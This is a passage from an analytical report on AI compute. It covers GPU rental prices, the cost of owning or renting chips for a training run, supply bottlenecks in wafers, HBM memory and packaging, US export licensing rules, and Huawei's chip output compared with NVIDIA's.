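According to Blockworks' *Friday charts*, NVIDIA's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, replied that A100 chips sold six years earlier were still running at full utilisation. That shows the chips still work and have users, but the dispute is about how much they earn, and a chip can be in constant use while renting for a tenth of its original price.

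Owners have little reason to switch off an old chip to save on running costs. At Epoch AI's electricity price, an H100 with its share of the server and cooling costs about 13 cents an hour to power, and rents have never fallen close to that.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a history of H100 rents. The table shows the middle half of prices on one-year contracts.

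| Period | H100 rent, $ per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 |

Until October 2025 the evidence favoured the sceptics. The midpoint had dropped 44% in about two and a half years, and most people in the industry expected it to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. It then rose almost 40% in five months. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the recovery to demand from AI agents and to a jump in memory prices, which made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed buying them. Customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years before. SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals, so it has an interest in a lively market. But a16z's *Charts of the Week* also reports that CoreWeave's renewals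 in late 2025 were only 5% below the original price.

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the H100 rented for $2.95 in late November 2026, near its 2023 level. The next table divides the November rents by 8-bit speed, assuming that a B300 is as fast as a GB300.

| Chip | Rent, $ per GPU-hour | Speed, H100e | Rent per H100e-hour, $ |
|---|---|---|---|
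| H100 | 2.95 | 1.0 | 2.95 |
| H200 | 6.88 | 1.0 | 6.88 |
| B200 | 9.52 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| B300 | 10.85 | 2.5 | 4.3 |

The oldest chip is the cheapest for arithmetic. The H200 rents for more than twice as much as the H100 although it has the same processor, which suggests that customers are paying for memory to run models. One week's prices are weak evidence, though, because the H200's price had risen 15% in the previous seven days. Price estimates also depend on how the data are collected. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

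Tunguz (2026), an investor, reads a widening gap between B200 and H200 rents as a sign that older chips are losing value. The gap was $1.80 in the spring and $2.64 in November. But the gap can widen while both rents rise, and an owner recovers a chip's purchase price from the rent that chip earns.

Limited power is a better reason to expect early retirement. At November rents, one megawatt of H100s earns about $19 million a year, and one megawatt of B300s about $41 million. An owner with plenty of power can run both, but one who cannot get more would more than double the income from each megawatt by replacing H100s with B300s, even though the H100s still make money.

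Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for open-weight models extends the useful life of older GPUs. It calculates that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. One cloud operator quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* already has GPUs in use beyond the usual six-year accounting schedule.

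The shortage behind the 2026 rents may be ending. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11 as Anthropic handed some back. The prices AI companies charge customers have also been falling while GPU rents rose (Phillips 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*), and the two cannot diverge for ever.

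Five or six years is a reasonable central estimate of server life for a site budget. The H100 has held its value well so far, but it is only about four years old, and there was a shortage during the last of those years. A planner should also check that the project would still be viable if the servers lasted only three years.

### Owning or renting for one run

The example run needs 58,000 GB300s for 100 days, or 139 million GPU-hours. Owning the 135 MW site costs about $1.15 billion a year, or $2.26 per GPU-hour if the chips are always available for useful work. At that rate, the run's share is $0.31 billion. With a three-year server life, the cost per GPU-hour rises to $3.45.

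Rents depend heavily on how long the customer commits. According to prices Cape Fear Advisors collected from company filings and presentations, CoreWeave charges about $40 million per megawatt-year on contracts of three to six months, IREN charges more than $20 million on three-year contracts, and Microsoft pays IREN $9.7 million on a five-year contract. The length of the commitment explains only part of the difference, since NVIDIA's five-year contract with IREN costs it about $18 million per megawatt-year, nearly twice what Microsoft pays. The contracts also differ in date, chips and the customer's credit.

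| Way of getting the chips | Cost of the 100-day run, $ billion | Total commitment, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Own, with other work all year | 0.31 | 5.1, plus running costs |
| Own, idle after the run each year | 1.15 | 5.1, plus running costs |
| Five-year lease at $9.7 million per MW-year, with other work | 0.36 | 6.5 |
| Three-year lease at $20 million per MW-year, with other work | 0.74 | 8.1 |
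| Rent GB300s for 100 days at $10.85 an hour | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Rent 146,000 H100s for 100 days at $2.95 an hour | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At these prices, an owner who would otherwise rent GB300s breaks even after using the site for 76 days a year. The break-even point is 111 days if the alternative is renting H100s at $2.95, and 193 days at October 2025's H100 price of $1.70. Most frontier developers easily exceed all three thresholds, since they also have experiments to run and users to serve. A government that wants one model and has no plans for the chips afterwards would save several billion dollars in commitments by renting, provided that someone would rent it a cluster of that size for 100 days.

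SemiAnalysis finds that clusters of 50 MW and above usually go to AI companies on four- or five-year contracts, and in early 2026 it had trouble finding even 64 H100s for short-term rental. Customers often have to pay a quarter or more in advance. A developer that signs a long lease takes on the risk that rents will fall. In December 2026 some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

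Lessors carry some of that risk too. Microsoft will pay IREN $48 million per megawatt over five years, only slightly more than the $43–45 million per megawatt the site cost to build. IREN also has to cover power, staff and interest, so its profit depends largely on what the building and the chips can earn after the contract ends.

Renting suits smaller runs much better. Pre-training a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes about 2,800 H100s for 100 days, which would cost $20 million at November's rental prices. A developer could find that many chips to rent without building a site, and so wouldn't have to find another use for one after the run.

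## Checking whether enough chips can be made

Budgeting for 58,000 GB300s, or for the Rubin GPUs that replace them, means assuming the chips will arrive on time. World output is easily large enough for the example run, but a handful of companies make the critical parts, and their biggest customers have already reserved much of the output planned for 2027 and 2028.

### The steps and the firms that can do them

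Chipmaking starts with a lithography machine, which projects circuit patterns onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds the circuits on each wafer, which is then cut into dies. Labels such as "5 nm" and "3 nm" identify manufacturing processes, and newer processes have smaller numbers. Memory makers produce HBM in separate plants, TSMC joins the processor dies to the memory, and contract manufacturers such as Foxconn build the servers.

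| Step | Firms | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | About two years: ASML's expansion announced in July 2026 is for 2028 |
| Processor wafers, 5 nm and below | TSMC (about 90%), Samsung, Intel | About 18 months for another fab on an existing process and site, five to seven years for a new process |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Years where the maker must first build a cleanroom |
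| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC; also SPIL, Amkor and Intel | About a year for TSMC to add 70% |
| Server assembly | Many | Shortest, since it needs no cleanroom |

The 18 months comes from a 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, that TSMC added to its plans in October 2026. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript of the company's earnings call, TSMC expects volume production there in the first half of 2028. Even after a fab is built, its machines must be installed and adjusted before it can produce chips. At TSMC's second Arizona fab, which was completed by April 2026, this will take until the third quarter of 2027.

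Once the capacity exists, a chip still takes months to make. Epoch AI assumes that the fab finishes a processor wafer about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. Chips delivered in June therefore depend on wafers that leave the fab in spring, and on capacity that companies decided to build years earlier.

### How the bottleneck moved

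Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's wafers, HBM and CoWoS packaging went into chips from the four largest US designers, NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. For wafers, the researchers converted the number of chips into demand with

$$\text{wafers} = \frac{\text{chips}}{\text{chips per wafer} \times \text{die yield} \times \text{packaging yield}}$$

where yield is the fraction that work. Packaging yield matters because a failed package wastes the processor and the memory inside it.

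Epoch AI estimated the supply of 3 nm wafers from TSMC's accounts. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from these wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At an assumed $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and dividing by TSMC's 90% share gives about 445,000 worldwide. SemiAnalysis had separately estimated 385,000 for TSMC, so the method seems accurate to within several per cent. The packaging figures are based on analysts' reports of TSMC's capacity, and the HBM figures are based on memory makers' revenue. Epoch AI is more confident in its annual totals than in its figures for any single quarter.

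| Component | Four designers' share, Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 | All of 2025 | NVIDIA alone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% | 87% | 59% |
| HBM | 64% | 85% | 97% | 90% | 69% |
| 3–5 nm wafers | – | – | – | 10–12% | 7% |

Packaging was the first bottleneck. In the winter of 2024–25, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 66,000 a year later, and the designers' share of it fell.

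HBM became the tighter constraint during 2025. Much of the supply outside the 64% share for late 2024 was not spare, according to Epoch AI, because Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before US export controls took effect that December. NVIDIA also put far more memory in each chip, with 288 gigabytes (GB) in a B300 compared with 80 GB in an H100. Its HBM consumption rose from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the whole market roughly doubled, from $18 billion to $35 billion. Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027.

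Processor wafers were a less strict limit than HBM because most wafers went into phones, PCs and other products. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 10% to 12% of the wafer supply. The highest estimate assumes a longer gap between wafer production and chip sale, so it compares 2025's chips with an earlier, smaller supply. At 11%, the designers could have doubled their use if all other buyers had given up about an eighth of their wafers. The designers already used 97% of HBM, so they could have gained little more by outbidding other buyers.

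They could also afford to bid high for wafers. Wafers made up 13% of the four designers' component costs in 2025, so doubling the wafer price would have raised those costs by 13%. Components also cost much less than the finished chip. Epoch AI puts the parts of an H200 at $3,480, and even the older H100 sells for about $26,000.

### Wafers become scarce too

AI designers lost much of this flexibility in 2026, when Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all moved onto TSMC's 3 nm process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis paper, estimates that AI takes just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10–12%, because they cover a single process and include general-purpose processors and network chips for AI servers. At the 2027 share, AI chip production could grow by only 16%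 even if AI took all the remaining 3 nm wafers.

Phone makers could still release some wafers. Memory prices have made phones more expensive, and weaker sales would reduce how many processors phone makers need. Chiam and colleagues calculate that TSMC could make around 700,000 more Rubin GPUs if phone makers gave up a quarter of their 2026 supply, or about 109,000 wafers. Those GPUs would need about 200 million GB of HBM, which is nearly 5% of the year's demand by the same researchers' figures, and memory makers have none to spare.

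Packaging may still be a problem. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described its shortage as easing, partly because TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it could not make. Four months later, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed competition from Intel's packaging technology, which would let TSMC sell more wafers. The research firm TrendForce, in a forecast carried by I-Connect007, expects the severe shortage to ease only slightly by 2027. All three components are now so close to fully booked that the limiting one can differ between chips and change within months, so a planner should ask the supplier about each of them.

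### What the components cost

The four designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025.

| Component | 2024, $ billion | 2025, $ billion | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 12.1 | 31.5 | 2.6× |
| Packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 | 2.1× |
| Processor wafers | 3.1 | 7.0 | 2.3× |
| Boards, power parts and other | 2.8 | 5.3 | 1.9× |
| Total | 22.0 | 52.1 | 2.4× |

HBM accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase. Its share of component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

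In 2026 the shortage spread to ordinary memory, the kind that phones and servers use. Storing a bit in HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as storing it in ordinary memory, and the newest version, HBM4, takes nearly four times as much. Moving wafers to HBM therefore removes far more ordinary memory than it adds HBM. Ordinary memory became so expensive that its profit margins matched or passed those on existing HBM contracts, so memory makers no longer had a financial reason to move more lines to HBM. Chiam and colleagues expect designers will have to pay more for HBM in the 2027 contracts.

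Weaker sales of consumer electronics would help only a little. A 10% fall in sales would free an estimated 3% or so of the world's memory production capacity. Because HBM needs three times as much area per bit as ordinary memory, converting all of that capacity would increase the HBM supply by roughly a tenth.

The memory shortage affects the price of an AI chip less than the size of the shortage suggests. If memory makes up two-thirds of the H200's $3,480 in parts, it costs about $2,300, or 9% of the H100's selling price. Doubling HBM prices would then add about 9% to the price of the chip, provided NVIDIA passed on only its extra cost. The price of a server is more exposed to the shortage because it also includes ordinary memory, which a quotation for GPUs alone would leave out. NVIDIA has tripled the ordinary memory attached to each general-purpose processor, to 1,536 GB, so a Rubin rack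 with 36 of these processors holds about 55,000 GB of it, compared with 21,000 GB of HBM.

SK Hynix kept 80% of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. Makers of phones, PCs and games consoles have much thinner margins and are finding it harder to avoid raising prices, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026).

### How long the memory shortage could last

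SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects the memory shortage to be worst in 2027 and to last until 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). By October the company had long-term agreements with 14 customers, four more than in the previous quarter. The agreements covered over half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as the company could ship, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026).

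SK Hynix sells long contracts, and customers are more willing to sign them if they expect a long shortage. Its claim to have sold out through 2029 also counts deals still under negotiation. Memory makers have a history of building too much after a boom, and *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' fears that they would do so again. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity. SK Hynix's share price fell by just over half between the middle of the year and late October, mostly because of worries that AI spending would slow.

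The signed contracts are better evidence than either forecast, and they run to 2028. A buyer whose site opens in 2027 or 2028 can reasonably assume that memory will be scarce and expensive. A buyer whose site opens in 2029 or later has less reason to sign a long contract at today's prices, and could ask for a price that follows the market.

Chip designers are also adapting to what memory makers can produce. Nexithon Technologies reports that NVIDIA lowered Rubin's memory bandwidth by 13% so that more of the available HBM4 would meet its requirements. This gives buyers more chips, but each generates text somewhat more slowly.

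### Who gets the chips

TSMC has to decide which customers go without wafers, because it has raised prices much less than it would take to bring demand down to supply. If it raised them that far, the wafers would go to the highest bidders. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) cites industry sources on a further increase of up to 15% for 3 nm wafers in the second half of 2026. That would take a $20,000 wafer to $23,000 and add about 2% to the component cost of an AI chip. Wei said in July that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase, and that TSMC wanted them to succeed. In November 2025 he had said that advanced capacity was roughly a third of what major customers planned to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced node capacity falls short of AI demand*.

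In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that TSMC does not "play favorites". Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a kingmaker and find that it gives AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics, because AI chips' large dies and complex packaging bring in more money. They forecast that phone makers will be almost pushed out of the 3 nm process in 2027, which supports this finding, although some phone makers had already planned to move to the newer 2 nm process.

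TSMC also discounts its customers' forecasts, because Wei believes they add up to too much. Its staff check the progress of AI data centers, including the buildings and racks, so that its chips don't end up in storage. By October it was sending teams to check construction and power at sites in the United States. A developer that has a building and a grid connection is therefore in a stronger position to get chips than one that has only a budget.

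Memory makers rely more on contracts and advance commitments. They had settled much of their 2027 allocation by August 2026, according to *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026). Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the ASML machines to equip them. Even for large companies, supply is not guaranteed. TrendForce found that Google's chip output was growing more slowly than demand because the company was late in securing critical components.

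### A buyer with money but no place in the queue

A government would normally buy finished systems from NVIDIA or a server maker rather than order wafers or HBM itself. The seller would have its own reserved components and other customers waiting. The example run would be a small order of 16,600 to 29,000 Rubin GPUs, depending on how close Rubin comes to its rated speed in training. At Chiam and colleagues' ratio of about 6.4 GPUs per wafer, that takes 2,600 to 4,500 wafers, or less than 3% of one month's 3 nm output. The GPUs' memory would be less than 0.2% of HBM demand in 2026. A run ten times as large, near the likely frontier of December 2026, would use up to 28% of a month's 3 nm wafers and 1–2% of a year's HBM.

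NVIDIA could fill the smaller order by making other customers wait a few days. Whether it would depends on what the buyer offers: a deposit, a commitment to later orders, or access to a new market NVIDIA wants to enter. The larger order would compete directly with orders from the biggest cloud companies, which buy every quarter.

Buying through a company that already has an allocation is usually quicker. A cloud company can install part of its own supply in the buyer's country or rent out chips that it runs elsewhere, though the buyer then pays the cloud company's margin and depends on its priorities. Finished servers also come onto the market when someone else's plans fail. The unsold servers and falling rents of November 2026 are evidence of this. They are compatible with a shortage of components, because suppliers had committed those chips months earlier and some of the customers no longer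 had the power to run them or no longer needed them.

A buyer who wants to take such chances needs a ready site. Based on Epoch AI's yearly costs, a 135 MW building without chips costs about $18 million a month in capital charges. The servers and network for the same site cost about $70 million a month if they arrive before the building is ready. When delivery dates are uncertain, finishing the building early is much cheaper than letting the chips arrive first.

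### New fabs in the United States, Japan and Europe

TSMC is building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and another five or six abroad. The table gives its schedule for new 3 nm fabs.

| Location | Volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | First half of 2028 |
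| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

These fabs will let TSMC make more AI chips, wherever the buyer is. But according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Wei told analysts in October 2026 that he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders. He expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip before then.

By 2030 the United States should be able to make a substantial number of AI processors. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion, for fabs at 2 nm and below and advanced packaging plants. It has given no firm schedule and says the pace will depend on customers' demand. The company is also assessing sites in Texas and talking to Elon Musk's Terafab project about running a plant there or elsewhere. Intel and Samsung offer alternatives, but TSMC's chief executive,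 C.C. Wei, says a chip designer needs about five years to adopt another manufacturer's process and reach high volume. Wei has an interest in keeping his customers, but if his figure is roughly right, a designer switching now would add little supply before 2030.

American fabs will not make the United States independent of Asia. TSMC starts each new process in Taiwan, close to its researchers. It began 2 nm production there in late 2025 and plans to start the next process, A14, in 2028, so the first 3 nm wafers from Arizona will already be a generation behind. The processors also need HBM, and two of the three companies that make it are South Korean. Producing chips outside Taiwan also costs TSMC more, and the company expects this to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next several years.

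If TSMC keeps to its schedule, Japan will have 3 nm production from 2028, which is advanced enough for a chip like Rubin. In Europe, TSMC's German plant will make chips for cars and industrial equipment on older processes, so it won't add to the supply of AI accelerators.

A country that hosts a fab also has no automatic claim on its chips. TSMC makes wafers to its customers' orders, and a chip designer can send dies made in Japan or Arizona abroad for packaging and sell the finished chips anywhere the law allows. A government that wants guaranteed supply from a plant it subsidises would have to make that a condition of the subsidy, and would still need agreements with the chip's designer and a memory maker. For a site opening before 2030, a delivery contract with a company that already has an allocation is more useful than a new fab nearby.

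## Checking who may buy the chips, and China's domestic alternative

A supplier may still need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, before it can deliver chips. BIS's rules cover foreign products that depend on American technology, so they apply to NVIDIA's chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan. China can't get the newest chips under these rules, so it is the main test of how far a country can go with domestic chips.

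### How the rules reached their present form

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a steady tightening since then, with some reversals. The government added HBM to the controls in December 2024. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Four months later, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

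The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, NVIDIA's slower chip for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December, President Trump announced that China could buy the faster H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, the legal news service JD Supra reports. BIS wrote this into its regulations in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

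On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences for advanced chips wherever they operate. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump officials disputed whether the subsidiaries had ever been allowed to buy the chips without one. A much broader rule, set out in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It places restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies, adds five countries to the licensing list and formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

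### Which buyers need a licence

BIS places countries under a US arms embargo, including China, in group D:5. Advanced chips also need a licence to enter countries in groups D:1 and D:4, and now Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China.

| Buyer and site | Licence for chips such as the GB300 or Rubin |
|---|---|
| German or Japanese company, at home | None |
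| Malaysian company, in Malaysia | Required |
| US cloud company, in Malaysia | None, but the exporter must report the sale |
| Any company, in Saudi Arabia or the UAE | Required |
| Chinese company's subsidiary, anywhere | Required, and BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Chinese company, in China | Required, and BIS presumes it will refuse |

In the five added countries, a government that wants a site quickly therefore has a reason to let an American cloud company own the chips. Chips sent to the Gulf still need a licence even if an American company owns them, because the exemption covers only those five countries, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar have long been in group D:4.

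Gulf buyers have obtained licences, but for limited numbers of chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, or the equivalent. Each approval would cover about 60% of the 58,000 GB300s in the example run. Planners in the region therefore have reason to check a licence's chip limit before paying for a building that could hold more.

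Even if a buyer otherwise needs no licence, the November rule requires one for chips going to any data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS measures TPP in trillions of bit-operations per second, so an H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a GB300 has 60,000 at its 4-bit speed. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, 200 GB300s or 86 Rubin GPUs, which is little more than one Rubin rack. Linked sites count together toward the limit. The rule also applies if the operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive, so a country that plans to rent out spare capacity should first decide whether to accept Chinese customers.

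### H200s for China

The January rule lets BIS review, case by case, applications to sell chips to China if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of about 4,800. The Blackwell B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000.

The seller must certify that exports to China will not delay American orders. The number of chips it ships to China may not exceed half the number it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States. The US government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

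In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it is allowing the sales because they will strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve them faster. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). If all ten were allowed that many, they could buy a million H100e in total, more than Huawei makes in a year.

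Few of those chips have reached mainland China. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that exports so far were minimal. The Chinese government then began issuing its own import licences, and James found that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

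On 17 November Colette Kress, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the chips but gave no reason. NVIDIA had sold China $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter to late October. At the H100's price of $26,000, that is about 92,000 chips, so either NVIDIA has yet to record most of the Hong Kong stock as sales or the 600,000 figure is too high.

### How much Huawei makes

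China's main domestic supplier is Huawei, whose Ascend chips are made mostly by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei estimated its chip output from how much memory it could obtain, since each chip needs a known amount.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | NVIDIA | NVIDIA ÷ Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 |
| H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
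| Total H100e | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 |

Huawei's output is just under 4% of NVIDIA's, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. The chip count is close to the 1.5 million that Huawei itself expected, as reported by the *Wall Street Journal*.

These totals are large enough for a single frontier run. The example run needs 146,000 H100s, which is equivalent to a sixth of Huawei's yearly output. But Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, is half as fast as the H100, so the run would need about 290,000 of them for 100 days. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 of them in 2026, and Chinese developers also need those chips for experiments and for serving users.

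### Memory

HBM is currently the biggest limit on Huawei's output. The next table shows where Epoch AI thinks the memory for the 1.5 million chips comes from.

| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

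Half of the chips do not use HBM. The 950PR reads memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, less than half the H100's rate. Huawei designed it for processing prompts, the stage of answering a request when memory bandwidth matters least. The figures for smuggled HBM are guesses. Epoch AI looked at two Samsung distributors suspected of smuggling, attributed their revenue above its usual level to smuggled HBM, and assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte.

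Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. Its output would stay near 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028 if it had only Chinese HBM.

Epoch AI separates the gap into the amount of usable HBM and the computation each company gets from a gigabyte of it:

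$$\frac{\text{NVIDIA output}}{\text{Huawei output}} = \frac{\text{NVIDIA HBM}}{\text{Huawei HBM}} \times \frac{\text{NVIDIA H100e per GB}}{\text{Huawei H100e per GB}}$$

If we count only Huawei's Chinese-made HBM, the total gap between NVIDIA and Huawei is 73 × 2.7, or about 200 times, in 2026 and 11 × 9, or about 100 times, in 2028. CXMT's expansion closes much of the memory gap, but NVIDIA's chips improve so quickly that the total gap only halves. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese makers, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only 11% of NVIDIA's output.

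### Transistors, dies and software

SMIC cannot buy EUV lithography machines, so it prints its finest patterns with older equipment and repeated exposures, which takes longer and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Rubin fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last until 2030.

Huawei also uses smaller dies. The 910C had two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them from TSMC, which Huawei had reached through another company in 2024. The 950 has two of about 400, probably because SMIC could not make larger ones economically. If defects fall at random with density *D*, the share of dies of area *A* that work is

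$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

Epoch AI illustrates this with the processor in a Huawei phone, which measures 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies work, the defect density *D* is 0.0026 per square millimetre. At that density, 18% of 665 mm² dies would work, compared with 35% of 400 mm² dies. Because more of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, each wafer would yield 3.3 times as many good ones. The real defect rate is not public, so the example reliably shows only that smaller dies increase the number of good dies per wafer, not by how much.

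Rubin has about twice the 950's processor area and twice its transistor density, so it has roughly four times as many transistors. Its rated speed is 17.5 times the 950's. The remaining factor of about four comes from differences such as circuit design, clock speed and a larger power supply, which suggests that Huawei could close part of the gap without better lithography.

Huawei's programming system, CANN, is also years behind NVIDIA's CUDA, and Chinese developers still prefer NVIDIA hardware when they can get it. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to NVIDIA.

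Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to NVIDIA's B200, which arrived in late 2024. SMIC's next process increases transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the fourfold gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per chip. In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack processor layers on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend chip to use it should arrive in 2030, two years after NVIDIA expects to ship its own stacked processors.

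### Horinger compared with Abilene

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how these weaknesses affect a site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that by August 2026 the site had 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power, at a capital cost of $6.4 billion. It uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and a further building planned for early 2028 will use the 950DT. The table compares both with OpenAI's Abilene site, whose cost is based on Epoch AI's general figure of $38 million per megawatt.

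| | Horinger, August 2026 | Horinger, next 950DT building | Abilene, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e | 81,000 | 37,000 | 1,019,000 |
| IT power, MW | 170 | 135 | 824 |
| kW per H100e | 2.1 | 3.6 | 0.81 |
| Capital cost, $ billion | 6.4 | 5.1 | 31 |
| Cost per H100e, $ | 79,000 | 138,000 | 31,000 |

For the same peak speed, Horinger needs 2.6 times as much power as Abilene, and 1.5 times as much as the first Colossus did in 2024 with H100s. It also appears to cost 2.6 times as much as Abilene for that speed, but this is not independent evidence. Horinger's $6.4 billion cost is almost exactly $38 million per megawatt, so Epoch AI seems to have calculated both sites' costs from their power, using the same rate.

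Chinese hardware may well be cheaper than that. The new building would hold about 76,000 chips, which would cost $1.5 billion at the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. The standard allowance for servers and network comes to $3.5 billion. The power ratio is more reliable than the dollar figures.

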